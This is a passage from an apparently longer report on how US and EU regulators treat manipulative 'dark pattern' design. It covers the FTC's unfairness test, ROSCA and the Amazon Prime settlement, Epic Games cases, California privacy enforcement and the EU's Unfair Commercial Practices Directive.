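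The proposal failed for practical reasons as well as political ones. In their final report in 1981, the FTC's staff still believed that children of six and under could not evaluate advertising, but they had not found a workable rule. A ban covering programmes in which young children made up at least 30 percent of the audience would have applied to one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20 percent threshold would have covered 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing. Up to four in five viewers of those programmes would have been older than the children the ban was meant to protect.

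The rule on sugary food had its own problems. Sticky foods can be worse for teeth than sweet ones, so a ban based on tooth decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins but not soda. The staff also had little evidence that the advertisements made children eat more sugar.

The FTC announced the end of the proceeding on 30 September 1981, the same month Schiller telephoned to ask about subliminal advertising. After those three years, FTC staff had good reason to be cautious, which may be why the attorney told him the agency would need proof of intent. The FTC's new definition of unfairness did not require such proof.

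### The three-part test

In June 1980 two senators asked the FTC whether Congress should limit its power to false or deceptive advertising. All five commissioners signed the reply, dated 17 December, which became known as the Unfairness Statement. The FTC stopped asking whether conduct was immoral, a question it had never relied on by itself, and made injury to consumers the centre of its test for unfairness.

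Congress wrote the test into law in 1994. Under Section 5(n), as it appears in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC may use public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

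This test requires harm but not a particular intent or technique. The effect on people's choices matters in deciding whether they could have avoided the injury. The commissioners explained in 1980 that most of their unfairness cases concerned sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", which is close to a definition of manipulation.

The commissioners' examples were extreme. Servicemen from the Holland Furnace Company took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought parts or services. Salesmen for the Arthur Murray dance studios would not let a customer leave the room until she signed a contract. Other sellers promoted fake cures to people with cancer. In a footnote, the commissioners conceded that undue influence in advertising is difficult to define, and said they would act against it only in cases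 of "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

A case against the pest control company Orkin shows how the test works. Before 1975, Orkin sold lifetime protection against termites for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the annual fee by about $7 on 207,000 of these contracts, although the contracts gave it no right to do so.

The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. Orkin's $7 increase cost 207,000 customers about $1.45 million a year and earned the company more than $7.5 million in all. Customers could not reasonably have avoided it, because they had already signed contracts that fixed the price. The FTC found no benefit to customers or competition that outweighed the harm. It ruled the increase unfair in 1986, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. A deception case would have been weak, because Orkin had kept its original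 promise for years.

If 100,000 customers of the fitness app each paid for five unwanted months at $15, they would also lose $7.5 million, and each would lose far more than an Orkin customer did in a year. A buried cancellation link benefits nobody except the company. It is harder to judge whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss, since they could have clicked nine times and some did. The FTC would want evidence that ordinary people tried to cancel and failed, such as records of customers who opened the cancellation menu and gave up on the fourth screen.

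### The return through billing

The FTC first applied the new test in a major case in 1984, over International Harvester tractors. Some models had a fault called fuel geysering, which could cause an explosion. The accident rate was below 0.001 percent, so the FTC considered the tractors fit for ordinary use and did not find the company's silence about the fault deceptive. But it did find the silence unfair, because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

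Most of the later successes were about money. In the early 1990s the FTC even won settlements over television advertising to children. In the ads, Santa Claus, Popeye and the Easter Bunny urged young viewers to call premium-rate 900 numbers, which typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute. The charges appeared on the parents' telephone bill, and the FTC argued that this was unfair because parents could not decline or control them. Under a 1992 law it also wrote a rule that bans advertising these numbers to children under 12, with an exception for genuine educational services.

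These children were probably no harder to influence than the children of 1978. The FTC could succeed this time because it had a specific charge to point to and a person who had never agreed to pay it. It also had a clear remedy, which was to stop the advertising of one kind of service to one age group.

Even so, the FTC made little use of its unfairness power for several years after Congress codified the test in 1994. In his FTC speech, Beales said the working rule was to avoid unfairness whenever staff could squeeze a practice into a deception case. On his first day back at the agency, staff showed him a case about "mousetrapping", in which trying to close a browser window opens several more. They planned to argue that the "x" in the corner was an implied promise that clicking it would close the window. Beales objected that future offenders could escape this argument by using a different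 symbol or providing no exit.

The FTC used unfairness instead in a 2001 case against Zuccarini, who had registered some 6,000 misspelled versions of popular web addresses. Visitors to his sites could either spend up to twenty minutes closing windows or turn off the computer and lose their work. The FTC did not have to prove that he had billed them. The case is good evidence that the unfairness test can cover a design that only obstructs users, at least when the obstruction is severe and the loss is easy to describe.

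The larger revival had begun in the late 1990s, when the FTC used its unfairness power against "cramming", the practice of putting unauthorised charges on telephone bills. Some operators collected phone numbers from sweepstakes entry forms and charged the owners small amounts through billing companies. Many people paid without noticing, and some who complained gave up. The FTC could have used deception against anyone who falsely told a complaining customer that she had to pay, but with unfairness it did not need to prove a lie and could also pursue the billing companies that passed the charges on. It later applied the same theory to unauthorised credit card charges. In 2003 it banned telemarketers from charging an account without the customer's express informed consent.

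The FTC then applied this approach to app stores. It brought a case against Apple over in-app purchases that account holders had not authorised, and similar cases against Google and Amazon. In the Apple case, the commissioners disagreed about what counts as a benefit. The majority weighed only the benefits of the challenged billing practice, not all the value customers get from the app store. If all that value counted, hardly any billing practice in the store could be unfair. The majority's reading was probably right for cases about manipulation, because otherwise companies with the most popular products would have the most freedom to trick their users.

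### Joe Camel and the problem of persuasion

The FTC also tried to use its unfairness power against persuasion that involved no billing, in a case over Joe Camel, the cartoon character R.J. Reynolds used to advertise Camel cigarettes. Beales reports that the FTC based its case on an extensive investigation, including studies of how the advertising affected under-age smokers, and not merely on the use of a cartoon.

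Parts of the test seemed to favour the FTC. Smoking causes severe injury, and it is hard to see a benefit in selling cigarettes to children who cannot legally buy them. The FTC could have argued that a 14-year-old is too young to avoid a risk he does not understand. Causation would probably have been the weak point, because friends and parents who smoke also influence teenagers to start, and Reynolds could have blamed them.

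The FTC never got a ruling on whether persuasion alone can be unfair. In 1998 the big tobacco companies reached a settlement with state attorneys general that banned cartoon characters, including Joe Camel, from tobacco advertising. In January 1999 the FTC dismissed its own case against Reynolds as moot, before the company had presented its defence.

Psychological harm is even harder to fit into the test. In 1980 the FTC said that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", though it allowed for extreme cases with clear tangible injury. It wanted to reassure advertisers that it would not ban commercials for offending some viewers' tastes. This limit was sensible, but it excludes much of the harm that manipulation can do.

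Suppose a game sends a teenager messages that make her anxious about letting her team down, and she plays for two hours a night instead of the one she intended. The harm from the extra hour isn't recorded anywhere. She may have enjoyed part of it, so the benefits are hard to separate from the harm, and the company can reply that she was free to turn off the messages. If the same game charges her father's card $15 without his consent, the amount is on his statement, he got no benefit from the charge, and he could not have prevented a purchase he knew nothing about.

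Anderson's fraud surveys suggest that people are also more likely to complain when they have been charged money. The father has a statement to send to his bank, but his daughter may not think anyone has wronged her.

### Is the test too narrow?

Beales defends the test because it limits officials to protecting people's choices. He argues that fast food and fast cars may do more harm than good, but customers know what they are buying, and the FTC should respect choices they could have made differently. If anyone is to overrule those choices, he thinks it should be Congress. Beales and Muris (2016), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, call the 1970s a disastrous decade in which the agency "tried to become the second most powerful legislature in Washington".

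The difficulty with this defence is that manipulation affects the choice itself. A customer who is worn down and gives up after four of a company's six screens "could have" clicked through the last two, but it is doubtful that her decision to stay deserves the same respect as a decision to eat a hamburger. The legal scholar Luke Herrine thinks consumer protection is moving away from Beales's view. His *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2023) argues that regulators spent decades trying to preserve choice by giving people better information. In the past decade, and more decisively under President Biden, officials recognised the limits of consumer choice and began to ask directly what is in consumers' interests.

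Beales reasonably worries that an official who decides what is good for people can easily become the national nanny of 1978. But the FTC can ask whether the seller put an obstacle in a customer's way, as it did with the furnaces and the browser windows, without judging whether she chose well. The test can therefore cover manipulation, and it works best when the obstacle is visible and the loss is measurable. It works badly for an advertisement or a stream of messages that changes what someone wants, since there may be no obstacle.

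Herrine also disputes the usual history of the power. In the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine*, he summarizes that history as one in which a vague moral standard led the FTC astray and a disciplined economic standard rescued it. On the rival account, the 1970s rules were popular, the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash, and the power shrank mainly because economists and lawyers with a narrower view of the FTC's job took over the agency.

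Each account explains part of the record. Westen's $16 million fund supports the rival account, but the *Post* was not an ally of the cereal industry, and the FTC's own staff could not write a workable rule. The years after 1980 support Herrine more strongly, because the three-part test stayed essentially the same while the FTC went from avoiding unfairness claims in the mid-1990s to bringing them against crammers, mousetrappers and app stores.

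Beales himself blames the quiet years on an agency "overly chastened" by past criticism, and Herrine (2025) writes of the "trauma of KidVid", after the nickname of the children's proceeding. They largely agree that officials' caution kept the power dormant in the 1990s, even though the law already allowed them to use it. When officials did use it again, they mostly pursued financial harm. Even the recent dark pattern cases against Epic Games and Amazon Prime were largely about charges that customers had not meant to accept.

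## When do American dark pattern cases succeed?

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. American regulators have succeeded mostly against tricks of this kind. They have recovered far less money from companies whose designs led people to give up their privacy, in large part because of the laws they had to work with.

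### Are dark patterns common, and do they work?

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) was the first large count of dark patterns and is now mainly of historical interest. Mathur and colleagues used an automated browser to collect text from about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 popular shopping sites, then grouped the text and searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of the sites. More popular sites were more likely to use them, and 22 outside companies offered them to shops ready-made. The true share was higher, because the crawler read only text. It also followed the path to a purchase, so it would not have found a buried cancellation link.

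The officials who examined subscription traders in early 2024 found dark patterns at about three-quarters of them. This does not show that dark patterns had spread since 2019, because they looked at a different kind of business and checked by hand.

*When the Abyss Looks Back* (March 2026) measured cookie consent banners on about 14,000 of the most visited web domains. Banners with only an accept button, which an earlier study had catalogued, had disappeared after regulators imposed large fines. Newer dark patterns had appeared, at rates that differed widely between the EU and the United States.

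*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) used an AI agent to request access to the data held by 356 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Dark patterns were widespread, and the most common were structural barriers that made the requests harder to complete. The agent missed many examples of some types, so the study probably understates how common those are.

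The best-known evidence that dark patterns work comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Luguri and Strahilevitz told a representative sample of American adults that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied what people had to do to decline it. About 11 percent of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26 percent of people who saw mild dark patterns and 42 percent of those who saw aggressive ones. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) lists hidden information, trick questions and obstruction as the techniques that Luguri and Strahilevitz found particularly effective.

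The aggressive designs made people angry, but the mild ones did not. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore hear most about aggressive designs, even though mild ones may be more profitable because customers don't resent them.

In a later field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) recruited users to install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw while browsing the web as usual. Hiding the options behind an extra click raised consent the most, while changes to colour and other visual features had smaller effects. Extra clicks are also the easiest kind of dark pattern for an official to document.

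These experiments show how a design affects a group, but they cannot identify which customers would have chosen differently. Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed basing a legal rule on the group result. A court could decide when a design is too manipulative to be lawful by using the kind of test companies run to compare versions of a page. Congress had already taken a simpler approach for subscriptions.

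### A law about what is on the screen

Congress passed the *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act* (ROSCA) in 2010 after a Senate committee investigated membership clubs. Hundreds of online retailers had been selling their customers' card details to other companies. Those companies made offers that looked like part of the original purchase, then charged millions of people for clubs they did not want. Many customers did not realise they had joined anything, because they had never given the club their card number.

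ROSCA bans this transfer of card details and also regulates every online sale with a "negative option", in which silence counts as agreement to pay. Free trials that turn into paid plans work this way, and so do subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller has three duties:

- It must clearly and conspicuously disclose all the important terms in text before it obtains the customer's billing information.
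- It must get the customer's express informed consent before charging her.
- It must provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

The fitness app would have to show its price and renewal terms before asking for a card number, get a clear "yes" to the subscription itself, and provide a way to cancel that an ordinary customer could understand and complete. A cancellation process that takes nine clicks might well fail the last requirement, although ROSCA sets no maximum.

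The FTC can prove most of this from the pages alone. It does not have to show that a particular customer would have cancelled if the cancellation process had been shorter, that she suffered a substantial injury, or that anyone at the company meant to trap her. The consent requirement comes closest to depending on what the customer was thinking, but courts apply it by asking whether a reasonable consumer would know that pressing the button meant joining and accepting the terms.

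This makes ROSCA much easier to use than the unfairness test but also narrows its reach. ROSCA does not cover a false countdown timer on a one-off purchase or a game that keeps a teenager playing for an extra hour.

### Why penalties matter more since 2021

For decades, when the FTC wanted refunds for customers, it usually sued in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency ask for an injunction, and most courts assumed they could order repayment as well.

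The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. The ruling overturned a $1.27 billion award the FTC had won from Scott Tucker, who ran deceptive payday lending businesses. It is the clearest example of the FTC proving its case and still losing the money.

The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains how the FTC must now recover money for a first violation of Section 5. The agency must first win an administrative case that ends in an order to stop the conduct. It must then file a second case in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that tries a new dark pattern could therefore keep what it earned unless the FTC won both cases.

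ROSCA avoids this problem because Congress made any breach of it count as a breach of an FTC rule. The FTC can therefore go straight to federal court and ask for both refunds and civil penalties. Penalties are especially useful because they do not depend on what customers lost. If a company only risks having to return the money it took, a dark pattern can still be worth the risk, since many companies will never be caught.

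To collect a penalty, however, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that a reasonable company in its position would have known. This is probably one reason penalties have been rare. The FTC said its 2025 settlement with Amazon was only the third ROSCA case in which it had obtained a penalty, nearly fifteen years after Congress passed the law.

### The case against Amazon Prime

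Amazon Prime, a membership that offers faster delivery and other benefits, costs $15 a month or $139 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. The American privacy group EPIC and its European partners had criticised Prime's design more than four years before the case ended, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The FTC notified Amazon of its investigation in 2021 and sued in June 2023.

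According to the pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025), many shoppers saw a page with an orange button offering free same-day delivery on the way to the checkout. Clicking it enrolled them in Prime, even if they never finished the purchase. In one version, the only way past the page without joining was a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery".

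Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad". Members had to confirm on three consecutive pages that they wanted to leave. The button on the first page said "Cancel My Benefits" but did not cancel anything. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 because the European Commission had raised concerns, but did not do so in the United States until October 2022. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, according to Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*.

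Amazon's internal documents made the case much stronger. One stated that "customers sign up without knowing they did", another called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer", and a third gave the goal of Iliad as getting better at keeping members who were trying to cancel.

The FTC also had data showing that many customers who started to cancel Prime but did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. They had not clicked a button to keep their membership, and some had moved to another page. This is good evidence that they wanted to leave, because people who had changed their minds would probably have used the membership. One of the FTC's trial attorneys also said that sign-ups fell whenever Amazon stopped using the disputed designs, and that Amazon then quickly brought the designs back. If that is accurate, Amazon had in effect tested whether the designs increased sign-ups.

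The documents were hard to get. The court's *Order Granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025) addressed the FTC's accusation that Amazon had systematically abused legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The pre-trial ruling also cites evidence that Amazon knew which employees were likely to have relevant documents and did not tell the FTC at first. An agency with less time or money might have had to argue from the screenshots alone.

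Amazon also had evidence in its favor. Several employees testified that only a few customers joined by accident, and the company had set up a team to reduce shoppers' frustration. Its experts found that people could locate and complete the cancellation process, and said it was similar to the process at other subscription services. Members could also cancel by telephone, email or online chat, although few did.

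### What the judge decided before the trial

Amazon's first defence was that ROSCA did not apply to Prime, because a customer accepts the offer once, when she clicks the button, and her later payments only carry out that agreement. Judge John Chun disagreed, reasoning that because membership continues until the customer cancels, Amazon treats her silence as acceptance of each new period. Courts had already reached similar conclusions about other companies' subscriptions, including Adobe's.

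On 17 September 2025, Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first of ROSCA's requirements, concluding that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. The screenshots showed that Amazon collected a shopper's payment details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. Amazon replied that it disclosed the terms when it asked for consent to use those details for Prime, but the law requires disclosure before the seller obtains the payment details.

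Chun left the other questions to a jury, because reasonable jurors could side with either party on the evidence about whether the terms were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancellation was simple. The FTC wanted "simple" to mean "easy", but he adopted Amazon's definition, "readily understood or performed".

The FTC's one clear win on Amazon's conduct concerned the order of two pages, which has little to do with manipulation. An honest offer of Prime in the same place would also have broken the rule. The questions closer to manipulation were still undecided, and the FTC might have lost on them. ROSCA is useful partly because the FTC can win under it on grounds that do not depend on how customers think.

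Chun also rejected two constitutional defences. Amazon argued that ROSCA was too vague, although it had told the court earlier in the case that the statute was clear. It also argued that the FTC was trying to restrict truthful speech. Chun answered that ROSCA regulates how companies sell things online and has at most an incidental effect on what they say. Sunstein worried that free speech protections would obstruct a general ban on manipulation, but they were little obstacle to this narrow one.

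The internal documents mattered most for penalties and for the three executives the FTC had sued. Chun held that two of them, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable if the FTC proved that Amazon had broken the law. They had authority over Prime and had repeatedly received reports about customers' problems, so the FTC did not need to show that they intended to deceive anyone. He left Russell Grandinetti's liability to the jury because Prime had not reported directly to Grandinetti until 2021.

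### The $2.5 billion settlement

Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, two days after the trial began, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). Lindsay and Ghani joined the settlement, and nobody admitted guilt. The court dismissed Grandinetti from the case, so the FTC got nothing from him.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and to put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unintentionally or had trouble cancelling, and said the fund would give them "full relief". But the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) caps each refund at $51, less than four months of Prime at the monthly price. A customer who unknowingly paid the $139 annual fee twice would get back less than a fifth of her money.

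Refunds go automatically to people who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year of membership. People who used up to ten can file a claim. Amazon must pay out at least $1 billion in refunds, but it gets back anything left in the fund after that, so the settlement could cost it closer to $2 billion.

The conduct terms, which bind Amazon for ten years, are specific enough for anyone to check. Amazon must offer a clear button to decline Prime, mention Prime on the button that enrols people, and show the price and the automatic renewal on every sign-up page. Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, confusing or time-consuming.

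The case also survived a change of administration. The FTC sued under President Biden's chair, Lina Khan, and settled by a 3–0 vote under President Trump's, Andrew Ferguson. In the fight over children's advertising, cereal companies could argue that the FTC was deciding what families should want, but few people will defend charging customers for a membership they did not know they had.

### Epic Games and cases without ROSCA

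ROSCA did not fit the FTC's other large dark pattern case, against Epic Games, because the purchases were one-off rather than subscriptions. The FTC relied on the unfairness test instead. It alleged that the confusing button layout in Epic's video game *Fortnite* led players to buy items with a single press, sometimes by accident. It also alleged that Epic let children run up charges without their parents' consent and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

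In December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The Supreme Court had already decided *AMG*, so the FTC could not have gone straight to a federal judge for the refunds. If Epic had refused to settle, the agency would have faced the long route of an administrative case followed by a second lawsuit. Epic also settled another dispute that day, agreeing to pay $275 million over alleged violations of a children's privacy law, which does carry civil penalties. The case shows that the unfairness test can still produce a large settlement, but the FTC can't count on the next company being as willing to pay.

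### What happened to the click-to-cancel rule?

In 2024 the FTC tried to set a clearer standard for subscriptions. Its "click-to-cancel" rule would have replaced a narrow 1973 rule on product-of-the-month plans. According to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), the new rule would have required sellers to get a customer's affirmative agreement to recurring charges and to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up.

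The second requirement would have been an improvement because an official can compare two processes by counting the steps. In the Amazon case, whether a process is "simple" was a question for the jury. The fitness app, which took one click to join and nine to cancel, would have clearly breached the requirement.

In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Custom Communications v. FTC*, before most of its requirements had taken effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for rules with a large effect on the economy. The court did not find the standard itself unreasonable. Congress had added the analysis requirement during a backlash against the agency in 1980, in the same statute that ended the plan to restrict children's advertising.

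The FTC formally restored the 1973 rule in February 2026, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reported. On 11 March it asked the public whether it should try again, with comments due by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The click-to-cancel rule was still not in force in May. After the March notice, the FTC would have to propose a text, analyse it and take comments again before a new rule could bind anyone, so a finished rule by the end of 2026 would be surprisingly fast.

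Ferguson may not be in a hurry to make a rule. He told Congress in May 2025 that suing offenders and winning helps consumers more than spending years drafting and defending a rule, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). The Amazon settlement supports his view, but that case took more than four years from investigation to settlement and bound one company, while a rule would have applied to every subscription seller at once.

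### State laws that name dark patterns

Some state privacy laws use the term "dark pattern." Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not valid consent. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, enforces the law alongside the state's attorney general. Cooley's *CPPA Enforcement Heats Up* (2025) lists the ban on dark patterns among the agency's priorities.

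The agency's first decision, in March 2025, was against the carmaker Honda for demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to stop the sale of their data (CPPA, 2025). Coblentz's *CPPA Enforcement Actions* (2025) describes the design faults in that case and two others. Venable's *Privacy Opt-Outs Remain in the Crosshairs* (2025) covers the agency's largest fine, against the retailer Tractor Supply.

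| Company | Who acted | Sum | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | Privacy agency, March 2025 | $632,500 | Unnecessary identity checks, and a cookie tool that made refusing harder than accepting |
| Todd Snyder, a clothing brand | Privacy agency, May 2025 | $345,178 | Demanded photo ID for every privacy request |
| Healthline, a health website | Attorney general, 2025 | $1.55 million | Cookie banner that did not turn off advertising cookies |
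| Tractor Supply | Privacy agency, 2025 | $1.35 million | Failures in handling requests to opt out |

InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* also reports a $1.1 million settlement with PlayOn Sports, a sports technology company. The privacy agency's four cases total about $3.4 million, roughly one seven-hundredth of what Amazon agreed to pay.

The fines look much larger relative to the number of people affected. Honda's violations affected fewer than 200 Californians, according to Simpson Thacher's *California Regulator Fines Honda $632,500 for Privacy Violations*, so the company paid more than $3,000 for each of them. Amazon's settlement came to about $71 per affected customer. California's totals are small partly because few people ask to opt out.

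The agency could also act without a complaint. Its case against Honda grew out of a review of connected cars it began in 2023.

Companies still can't tell exactly what counts as a dark pattern. All three of CalPrivacy's 2025 cases ended in settlements with no admission of wrongdoing (Muggli and Sandhu 2026, *Lessons Learned from 2025 CalPrivacy Enforcement*). The decisions show how the agency interprets the law, but a court could interpret it differently.

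### How often is "dark pattern" the legal ground?

There does not seem to be a published count of American cases by legal ground, but the largest cases suggest that very few rest on the term "dark pattern". Neither Section 5 nor ROSCA contains the term, so an FTC case under those laws cannot rest on it. Even the FTC's announcement of the Amazon settlement uses "subscription traps" and confusing interfaces instead.

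The term "dark pattern" matters more in California, though less than its place in the statute suggests. Honda's cookie tool comes closest to a pure dark pattern violation, because accepting took less effort than refusing. Todd Snyder's demand for photo ID broke a rule against collecting more data than necessary. California treated Healthline's broken banner as deceptive under its older unfair competition law, which would have applied even if the legislature had never mentioned dark patterns.

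## What have Europe's rules on manipulative design produced?

European law prohibited many manipulative designs before Brignull coined the term "dark pattern". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the EU adopted in 2005, covers nearly everything a business does to influence consumers before, during and after a sale. The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, added a ban on manipulative design by online platforms. These rules cover much more than ROSCA does and have led to many redesigned websites, but the fines under them have been rather small. Some of the largest European fines for manipulative design have come from data protection and cookie law.

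### Three layers of the 2005 directive

A directive binds companies only through national law, which each member state writes and national authorities and courts enforce. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net". The directive has three layers, and an authority has to prove more at each successive layer.

| Layer | What it forbids | What an authority must prove |
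|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | Listed practices, such as falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon | That the company did what the list describes |
| Misleading and aggressive practices | False or missing information, harassment, coercion and undue influence | The conduct, and that it was likely to change an ordinary customer's decision |
| General clause | Any other practice that falls short of professional diligence | The shortfall, and actual or likely material distortion |

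The original blacklist had 31 entries, and the EU has since added more. One forbids giving customers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract, a rule that would have applied to the Arthur Murray dance studios. Another forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something.

In the second layer, undue influence has a narrower meaning than in the law of wills and gifts. The directive defines it as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A lender pressuring a customer who is behind on payments could easily qualify. It is less clear that a shopping website has power over someone who can close the page.

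The general clause requires material distortion, a concept the AI Act later borrowed. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The original blacklist does not mention cancellation, so the fitness app would fall under the second layer. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, the directive requires them to consider "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. Requiring nine clicks to cancel what took one click to start fits that description well. The authority would still have to show that the cancellation process was likely to keep an ordinary customer paying, but it would not have to prove intent or calculate customers' losses.

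Nobody seems to have published a count of European cases by layer. The prominent cases suggest that authorities rely mostly on the blacklist and the rules on misleading practices, and use the general clause when a design fits no other rule. We would expect this if officials choose the ground easiest to prove.

### Who is the average consumer?

Authorities decide whether a practice is likely to change someone's decision by asking how it would affect the average consumer. The EU's Court of Justice describes this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A company can use this description to argue that its design did not distort customers' decisions, for example because a reasonably observant customer would have found the cancellation link.

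The directive makes an exception for groups that are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a company could foresee that a practice would affect only such a group, authorities judge it by its likely effect on the average member of that group. The exception helps children more than it helps tired or distracted adults.

In November 2024 the Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. The Italian lender Compass Banca had offered personal loan applicants insurance that was unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition and consumer authority feared that customers who saw both offers at once would think they could not get one without the other. It fined Compass Banca €4.7 million for an aggressive practice after the lender refused to leave seven days between the two signatures.

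The Court held that biases, including those caused by the way a choice is presented (framing), may impair an average consumer's judgement. It also held that presenting the two offers together is not aggressive or unfair in every case. An authority must establish that, in the circumstances, the bias could materially distort a reasonably observant person's behaviour. It may then impose a waiting period, provided that no less intrusive remedy would work.

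The ruling helps authorities because a company can no longer dismiss evidence about biases by claiming that the average consumer has none. Experiments like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, which showed how much a design changes the behavior of a whole group, are now relevant. But authorities still bear the burden of proof, and they will bring few cases if they need an experiment for every screen.

### Sweeps, and the settlements that follow

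As well as relying on complaints, national consumer authorities in Europe regularly check many websites at once for the same problem through the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network. In one such sweep, whose results the European Commission published in January 2023, authorities from 23 member states, Norway and Iceland checked 399 online shops for three dark patterns.

They found at least one of the three on 148 sites, or 37 percent. Seventy sites hid important information or made it hard to see, 54 used visual design or language to steer customers towards particular choices, and 42 had fake countdown timers. The timers matter most because the directive's blacklist already banned false claims that an offer is about to end. More than one shop in ten was apparently breaking one of the directive's clearest rules seventeen years after its adoption.

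The Commission said that national authorities would contact the shops and act further if necessary. There seems to be no public tally of how many shops changed their sites or paid a fine. The sweep is good evidence that breaches were widespread, but without such a tally it doesn't show that enforcement deterred them.

The network's coordinated actions against large companies are easier to follow. Consumer groups complained about Amazon Prime's cancellation process in April 2021. In July 2022, after talks with the Commission and national authorities, Amazon agreed to let European customers cancel in two clicks. The European authorities got this change sooner than the FTC did, but Amazon paid them no fine. Its settlement with the FTC came three years later and cost $2.5 billion.

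The network's action against the online marketplace Temu took longer. Authorities notified Temu of multiple infringements in November 2024 and accepted its promises on 26 November 2026 (European Commission, *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules*, 2026). Belgium, Germany and Ireland led the action, which covered more grievances than any of the network's earlier actions.

Temu agreed to stop displaying messages such as "almost sold out" that hurry customers into buying, and to remove games, such as a spinning wheel, that people had to play before entering the marketplace. The rest of the case was mostly about falsehoods and omissions, including fake discounts, fake reviews and a checkout that did not make clear that ordering meant paying. The forced games come closest to pure manipulation, since a spinning wheel can excite customers or wear them down without any false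 claim.

The promises also cover Temu's future designs, so if the same problems return in a new form, national authorities could impose fines of 4 percent or more of Temu's annual turnover in the countries concerned. But the Commission's list of main commitments includes no payment for what Temu had already done. A company that expects the same treatment can use a profitable design for two years and then only have to remove it.

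### The Dutch fine on Epic Games

In May 2024 the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) fined Epic Games €1,125,000 for pressuring *Fortnite* players to make purchases. Eighteen months earlier, the FTC had pursued the company over unintended charges in the same game.

ACM objected to messages such as "Get it now" and "Buy now" in a game that many children play. Directly urging children to buy is on the blacklist, so ACM did not have to show that the messages had led any child to buy something.

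ACM also objected to the game's shop, which offered items for a short time and displayed countdown timers. Some items stayed available after the timer ran out, so the timers were deceptive. ACM also found that the shop exploited children's vulnerability by pressing them to decide quickly for fear of missing out. The second finding required more judgement, because ACM had to decide what professional diligence demands of a company whose customers include children.

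Epic disputed the findings but changed the shop for Dutch players under 18 so that they would see only items available for at least 48 hours.

The case shows that under European law, regulators can penalise pressure itself, which the FTC has struggled to do since its attempt to restrict children's advertising. However, the fine was about one two-hundredth of the $245 million that Epic agreed to refund in the United States. The Netherlands has about a twentieth of the American population, so the fine was still only about a tenth as large per resident. The two cases concerned different conduct, but a company comparing them would reasonably worry more about unauthorised charges than about pressure on children.

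### Article 25 and the conduct it leaves out

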